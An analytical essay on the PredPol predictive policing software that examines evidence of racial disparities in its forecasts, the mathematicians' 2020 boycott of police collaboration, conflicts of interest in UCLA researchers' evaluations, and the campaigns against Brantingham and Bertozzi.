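According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, responded to the Oakland study by saying that the company did not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. He later told The Markup that PredPol's data came from "the victims themselves", who are likely to report a burglary or a stolen car.

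This is a good answer to the runaway loop argument, at least for Los Angeles. The owner of a stolen car will usually notice and report the theft whether or not a patrol has been past. Officers who visit a street more often may find more drugs there, but it is hard to see how they would find 20 per cent more stolen cars.

It doesn't describe how every customer used the software, though. The Markup found four police agencies using it to predict drug crimes, against the company's advice. Experts and police also said that some of the crime reports fed into the program came from officers. In Elgin, Illinois, the deputy police chief said that the data included incidents leading to arrests at a low-income housing complex, along with emergency calls. In 29 months, the program made 2,900 predictions for the complex and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. The deputy chief called this "bias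 by proxy".

Victims' reports can also be uneven, as Lum points out in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. The Markup cites federal surveys showing that victims reported less than a third of property crimes in 2020. Over five years, people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 per cent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. White victims were also less likely than Black or Latino victims to report violent crime.

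Because the program sends patrols only to the highest-ranked boxes, under-reporting by 12 per cent could drop a wealthy street from the map if many boxes have similar crime rates. The survey figures are national, however, and the racial gap is for violent crime, which the LAPD did not use PredPol to forecast. The figures make it plausible that the program sent too many patrols to poorer areas in Los Angeles, but they don't show how many. This is the part of the objection that the company's answer does not rebut, and it doesn't depend on a feedback loop.

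### The leaked predictions

The broadest evidence on where PredPol sent police comes from The Markup (2021) and the technology site Gizmodo. A Gizmodo reporter had found the company's predictions on an unprotected server linked from the LAPD's website. For each of the 38 police agencies, the reporters counted the predictions made between February 2018 and January 2021 in each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then compared the most heavily targeted 5 per cent of block groups with the whole city or county.

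In 32 of the 38 places, Black or Latino people made up a larger share of the population in the most-targeted areas than in the place as a whole. White people did in only 8, and low-income households were over-represented in 27. In one part of Northridge, a Los Angeles neighbourhood, most residents were white, but every prediction fell on a block where almost everyone was Latino.

The pattern is widespread but less uniform than The Markup suggested when it said the algorithm "relentlessly targeted" these areas. In the typical place, the correlation between the number of predictions and the Black share of residents was only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the correlation with the white share was −0.26. About ten places did not follow the trend, some because the boxes covered shopping-centre car parks in wealthy areas. The Inspector General had likewise found that the busiest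 boxes in Los Angeles were mostly business districts or police buildings. Census figures are a poor guide to whom officers meet in such places.

MacDonald called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that one department had created too many shifts, which produced extra predictions, and that at least 20 had stopped using the software before some of the predictions appeared. The reporters had already removed predictions dated outside each department's period of use. MacDonald's main defence was that some areas had more boxes because their residents reported more crime.

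The company's founders had found a similar pattern. In a 2018 study, a team led by one of them calculated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The team devised a version that spread patrols more evenly between the groups but predicted later crime reports less accurately. MacDonald told The Markup that the company did not adopt it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company did not give the study to its police customers.

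A department deciding whether to buy the software would have wanted to know about these disparities, but they don't prove that it was biased in the sense of sending more police to an area than the crime there warranted. If poorer neighbourhoods really had more theft, an accurate program would send more patrols there. The Markup had no independent measure of crime and, for nearly every department, no record of whether officers had gone to the predicted areas. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrests in those areas were about as common on days without a prediction as on days with one.

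MacDonald's defence has the same gap, since it treats reported crime as all crime. To settle the matter, someone would have to survey residents about thefts, both reported and unreported, in enough detail to compare neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac could use a health survey to estimate drug use, but they note that no such local benchmark exists for crime in general.

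## What researchers and universities owe for software the police use

A perfect survey of thefts would show whether PredPol sent patrols to the right places, but it wouldn't settle whether academics should have helped. The coalition's phrase "academic complicity" covers Brantingham's studies of burglary, his company's sales, the trial of its product, UCLA's investment and the LAPD's patrols. Different people were in charge of each, and it is possible to object to one and defend another.

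### Studying crime patterns

Mathematicians made the broadest attack on the research. On 15 June 2020, three weeks after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, ten of them sent a letter to the Notices of the American Mathematical Society asking colleagues to stop working with police departments. The letter appeared that October as *Boycott collaboration with police*, by Aougab, Ardila and colleagues (2020). Almost 2,000 people eventually signed it, according to the Just Mathematics Collective's *Abolition Mathematics* (2021).

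The letter's signatories wrote that it is "simply too easy to create a 'scientific' veneer for racism", as quoted in Salon's *Mathematicians urge peers to stop working on racist “predictive policing” technology* (2020). One of their examples was a week-long workshop in 2016 at a federally funded mathematics institute at Brown University, where 20 to 25 researchers worked with the police in Providence, Rhode Island, on real crime data. PredPol was a partner in the event. Christopher Hoffman, who signed the letter, told Popular Mechanics that when a large institute does this, it is like saying "this is something that we, as a community, value".

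They also wanted public audits, involving mathematicians, of any algorithm with a potentially high impact. They wanted data science courses to cover the ethical, legal and social implications of such tools, and urged mathematicians to work with community groups and oversight boards. Mathematicians can do this while boycotting work with the police, for example by checking police software for an oversight board.

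*Let's Take Responsibility For Our Math* (2020), a post on an AMS blog, supports the letter by arguing that even abstract mathematics finds uses, so those who study it are "all partially responsible for its use". Taken literally, this would make seismologists partly responsible for PredPol, which borrowed their equation. But responsibility surely depends on how close and foreseeable the use is. The seismologists could hardly have expected their work to direct patrol cars, whereas Brantingham's group worked with LAPD records and tested its forecasts on LAPD patrols.

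The Notices printed three letters opposing the boycott in the same issue. The Just Mathematics Collective's *Towards a Mathematics Beyond Police and Prisons* (2020) quotes two of them at length to rebut them. Ingrid Daubechies, Ezra Miller and Cynthia Rudin thought it irresponsible to cut short efforts to fix software that turns out to have racist effects, and complained that the boycott had no conditions for ending. Daniel Krashen argued that police patrols "will not simply end", so mathematicians who withdraw give up their chance to make the patrols less biased.

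Krashen's argument depends on the mathematicians who stay having some influence, and PredPol's history gives some reason to doubt that they would. A team led by one of its founders devised a version of the software that spread patrols more evenly between racial groups, and the company didn't adopt it. This is only one case, but a founder would presumably have more influence than an outside mathematician.

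The collective, which formed during the 2020 protests, goes further than the boycott letter. Its members believe that the police exist to protect an unjust social order, and that giving them even a completely unbiased algorithm would therefore be "an act of oppression". They compare it to offering slave catchers better technology in the hope of making their work more humane. This comparison will persuade only people who already think policing is beyond reform, a view that Krashen and the others dispute.

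The collective also lists as a "historical fact" that there is little evidence that policing reduces crime. That claim is too strong. Mohler and colleagues cite a Philadelphia experiment in which areas with intensive foot patrols had 23 per cent fewer crimes than comparison areas. The collective says its position is political and doesn't depend on finding an error in the research. Its members believe the harm of policing outweighs whatever crime it prevents, so this result would probably not change their minds.

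### Selling the software

Researchers who publish an equation have little control over who uses it. A company can choose its customers and decide what to forecast for them, so researchers who found one take on more responsibility than they had before. PredPol advised against predicting drug crimes, but four police agencies did so anyway. The company could presumably have refused to produce those forecasts. It could also have given its customers a founder's study of racial disparities in patrols, but didn't.

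Two years after the LAPD stopped using PredPol, Brantingham was still on the company's board, according to his disclosure in a June 2022 paper.

Lee Ohanian, a UCLA economist, defends the product as well as the research. In a Hoover Institution article, he writes that police departments have used Brantingham's work to reduce crime and cut costs, and that it is saving the LAPD about $9 million a year. If that were right, selling the software would be a public service. But he doesn't explain where the figure came from, and the LAPD had stopped using the program by 2022, when he wrote the article.

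MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, defended the company to Popular Mechanics as he usually did, by saying that it used victims' reports and not arrest data. Tarik Aougab, one of the boycott letter's ten authors, replied that the bias starts earlier, with the decision that something like passing a counterfeit bill is a matter for the police. He added that many people are too afraid of the police to call them.

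Aougab's second point is a good reason to distrust the data, but it complicates the critics' argument about over-policing. If people in heavily policed neighbourhoods report fewer thefts, a program that relies on victims' reports will send fewer patrols there, not more.

### Testing one's own product

The coalition is right about who owned stock in PredPol. The 2015 paper by Mohler and colleagues had seven authors, and five of them held stock, including Brantingham and Bertozzi. The other two, Malinowski of the LAPD and Mark Johnson, head of analysis at Kent Police, worked for police forces that were trying out the product.

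The researchers have a reasonable defence, since they disclosed this and designed the trial to make cheating hard. The program and the analyst had both produced their maps before one was chosen at random.

Those precautions did not limit how the researchers presented their results. They wrote in the abstract that patrols using the program's forecasts "led to" a 7.4 per cent reduction in crime, a stronger claim than the trial could support. Researchers with no stock to protect also overstate their findings, so this doesn't prove that money influenced the claim. But a reader can't tell whether it did, and the usual remedy is to have someone else evaluate the program. The Inspector General's review came only in 2019, more than seven years after the Foothill trial began.

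### The Community Safety Partnership study

The coalition also objected to Brantingham's evaluation of the Community Safety Partnership, an LAPD programme he did not invent. Under the programme, which began in 2011, officers spend five years in one neighbourhood, usually a public housing development. They run youth activities, help children get safely to school and treat arrest as a last resort. In *Evaluation of the LAPD Community Safety Partnership* (2020), Leap, Brantingham and colleagues concluded that the programme works. Jorja Leap, a UCLA professor of social work, led the study, and Brantingham led its analysis of crime.

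For that analysis, the researchers had to estimate how much violence there would have been without the programme. No single neighbourhood was similar enough to serve as a comparison, so they combined many, weighting them to match the housing developments' record of violent crime before the programme started. They counted any later gap between the developments and this combination as the programme's effect. Over six years, two developments in Watts had about 221 fewer violent crimes than predicted, including seven fewer homicides. Most of the gap appeared after mid-2014.

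The coalition's first complaint was about the study's funding. According to LAist's *The LAPD Is Doubling Down On A Community Policing Program*, it pointed out that some of the study's donors had also paid for an expansion of the programme in 2017. One was the Weingart Foundation, whose board included a police commissioner, Steve Soboroff, who denied that this was a conflict of interest. Activists also objected to Brantingham's role because of PredPol.

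Connie Rice, a civil rights lawyer who co-founded the programme, said in the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD community policing has prevented crime and made residents feel safer* (2020) that she raised money for the study because she feared the programme would end without outside validation. The study's advisory committee included a retired LAPD assistant chief and a member of the Urban Peace Institute, which had trained the programme's officers. With supporters of the programme so closely involved, the study seems less independent than the word "outside" suggests.

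The evaluators can point to the scale of the work and to some unwelcome findings. The $500,000 study included 110 interviews, 28 focus groups and 425 hours of observation, and Rice took no part in the research. Leap and colleagues reported that officers and residents were unsure what the programme was for. One resident complained that officers "only help the good kids" and avoided teenagers drifting into gangs. But most residents surveyed had a good impression of the programme, and Leap said it had "literally changed" people's lives.

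The estimated effect of the LAPD's Community Safety Partnership on crime shrank as the research continued. *Impact Evaluation of the LAPD Community Safety Partnership*, a September 2020 draft by Kahmann, Hartman and colleagues, put the reduction at 6.55 violent crimes per development every six months. For two developments over six years, that comes to about 157, down from an earlier estimate of 221. In the journal version of June 2022, Kahmann and colleagues called the reductions "modest but statistically insignificant", meaning they were too small to rule out chance.

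Leap and Brantingham co-wrote all three versions, and the draft and the journal article both disclosed Brantingham's seat on PredPol's board. The last result counts against the suspicion that he would find whatever the police wanted. By then, however, the LAPD had already used the first result, citing the UCLA evaluation to explain why it created a Community Safety Partnership Bureau in July 2020. The study could lend the police UCLA's authority even if everyone involved acted honestly.

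### The university as investor and promoter

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2021) announced that records it had obtained from UCLA showed that the UCLA Foundation had bought a stake in PredPol. It concluded that the university "profits off of PredPol's harm". The purchase alone doesn't show that UCLA profited, because an investor can lose money. The announcement doesn't give the size or date of the purchase, or any return on it.

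The purchase also differs from how the University of California usually acquires shares in a company. According to its *Innovation Transfer Operations*, the university accepts shares when it licenses an invention, or in return for services such as letting a start-up use its facilities. The Regents, the university's governing board, hold those shares. The foundation is a separate non-profit corporation, as UCLA explains to donors. That separation may matter legally, but it does little to answer the critics, since the foundation raises money for UCLA and uses its name.

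Universities often invest in companies that their professors start, and can reasonably argue that this helps put research to use and raises money for more of it. But it becomes a problem when a university also vouches for the product, as UCLA did in its 2015 press release. If UCLA's foundation already owned its stake in the company at the time, UCLA should have said so, but the date of the purchase isn't known.

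There is no known official UCLA reply to the 2019 letter, which the signatories addressed to the Police Commission, not the university. UCLA did respond to a different set of demands in June 2020. The LAPD had used the university's Jackie Robinson Stadium to hold people arrested at protests, and faculty members formed a group to seek "divestment from the police state", according to the UCLA Luskin Institute on Inequality and Democracy's *DIVEST/INVEST*.

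On 26 June the chancellor, Gene Block, and the provost, Emily Carter, told faculty that the university could not cut all ties with the police (UCLA, 2020). They recalled how much it had relied on the LAPD and other forces when a professor was shot dead on campus in 2016. They promised to employ mental health professionals for some emergencies and defended a new advisory council on public safety that the faculty had opposed. Their letter was about campus policing and didn't mention PredPol or Brantingham, so it can't count as UCLA's defence of the research.

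### The fight over the emails

In July 2020, the coalition asked the LAPD for Brantingham's emails with police officials, hoping to learn more about these relationships. It says that it offered to accept the emails later, but that the department ignored or rejected its proposals and had released none by the time the coalition sued for them in 2021. The suit was the coalition's fourth against the LAPD under California's public records law.

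The coalition says UCLA accepted that Brantingham's messages about PredPol were public records but withheld them. It published this account on the day it sued the LAPD.

Opponents can use requests for a professor's emails to harass him, and the more than 1,690 records the LAPD had found would take time to review. But the public has an obvious interest in messages between a company's founder and a police force using its product. They might show whether the LAPD ever paid Brantingham, as the signatories of the April 2019 letter alleged, and whether he was dealing with the department as a scholar or a supplier.

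### Using the forecasts

It would be unfair to hold a researcher responsible for everything a police force does with a forecast. Brantingham didn't command any patrols, and the LAPD used the forecasts very differently from the way they were used in the trials. By January 2019, most visits to the forecast boxes lasted less than a minute.

Andy Mills, the police chief in Santa Cruz, put the responsibility on the police. His department, the first to use PredPol, suspended predictive policing in 2017 and banned it in 2020. Mills said it could have been effective if officers had worked with residents to solve problems instead of using it "to do purely enforcement", according to Popular Mechanics.

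This defence is limited because the researchers also tested how officers would use the maps. In the Los Angeles trials, officers were told to "get in the box" and police what they saw. Mohler and colleagues wanted to compare places, not tactics, and let officers decide what to do there. An officer who stopped someone in a box without good reason was at fault, but the stop was also a foreseeable result of the method being tested. The researchers are much less responsible for a distant department's use of the software for drug crimes against the company's advice, although the company could have prevented it.

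### When criticism becomes pressure

Brantingham's defenders say the campaign punished him for his ideas. The main account comes from Manson, who announced his retirement in 2022 in an essay attacking what he called the "woke takeover" of universities. He describes Brantingham as an unusually generous colleague and says the students' 2018 resolution made him a pariah. Brantingham taught a popular course, "The Ecology of Crime", which counted towards the sociocultural anthropology requirement. According to Manson, the sociocultural faculty barred Brantingham from using their course numbers, so he had to offer it under a different kind of number, and he stopped attending faculty meetings.

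This angry testimony comes from one colleague. Manson says much of what he witnessed happened in confidential discussions, so outsiders can't check it. Ohanian relies on Manson for his account of the ostracism, so he doesn't independently corroborate it. Manson twice offered to help Brantingham, including by defending him publicly if Brantingham wished. He says Brantingham thanked him but asked him to stay out of it.

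Despite the pressure, Brantingham went on to lead the crime analysis in a large study and was still teaching the course in 2022. The university never carried out the investigation the students wanted. But people can be treated badly without losing their jobs, and a department that shuns someone over his research may discourage others from studying the subject.

Academic freedom doesn't entitle a professor to customers or collaborators. The Police Commission could reject Brantingham's research, and mathematicians could refuse to work with the police, without denying him anything he was owed. Asking university officials to investigate him is more serious. An inquiry into whether he had concealed a financial interest would be routine, but the objections in the published extracts from the resolution are to what his research implied about race and policing. An investigation on those grounds would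 threaten a scholar for his conclusions. If Manson is right about the course numbers, that was worse, because the people responsible had power over Brantingham's teaching and the course was not a police product.

Bertozzi's case is harder to judge. The Association for Women in Mathematics (AWM) had chosen her to give its 2021 Noether Lecture, which it awards jointly with the AMS, but the lecture was cancelled after protests about her work on predictive policing. A panel on ethics replaced it, according to the AMS's *AWM Panel on Ethics in Mathematics* (2021). In *Letter to AWM from student chapters*, students demanded that the association also condemn predictive policing research and withhold her $500 prize and plaque. Nobody has a right to a prize, but taking one back because of somebody's research is meant to warn other researchers against similar work.

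The students' evidence was also weaker than they thought. They relied on Lum and Isaac's Oakland study, which tested the algorithm on police records of drug crime, not on data about drug use as the students wrote. PredPol advised its customers not to forecast drug crime.

Some critics would agree that they were applying pressure, and think it justified. The Just Mathematics Collective says the boycott is meant to make oppressive uses of mathematics "less professionally acceptable". It denies that the letter targeted any individual, although the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition says the letter "singled out" Brantingham's work with the LAPD. The collective also rejects the idea that designing a policing algorithm makes someone an expert on policing. It would rather listen to prisoners, community organisers and the people the police stop, none of whom had a say when the researchers and the LAPD began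 their trials.

This is a good argument for giving residents a say over what the police buy and test in their neighbourhoods, but a much weaker one for deciding what a professor may study or teach. The LAPD stopped using PredPol while Brantingham was still teaching and publishing at UCLA, so the critics did not need to stop his research to end the department's use of the software.
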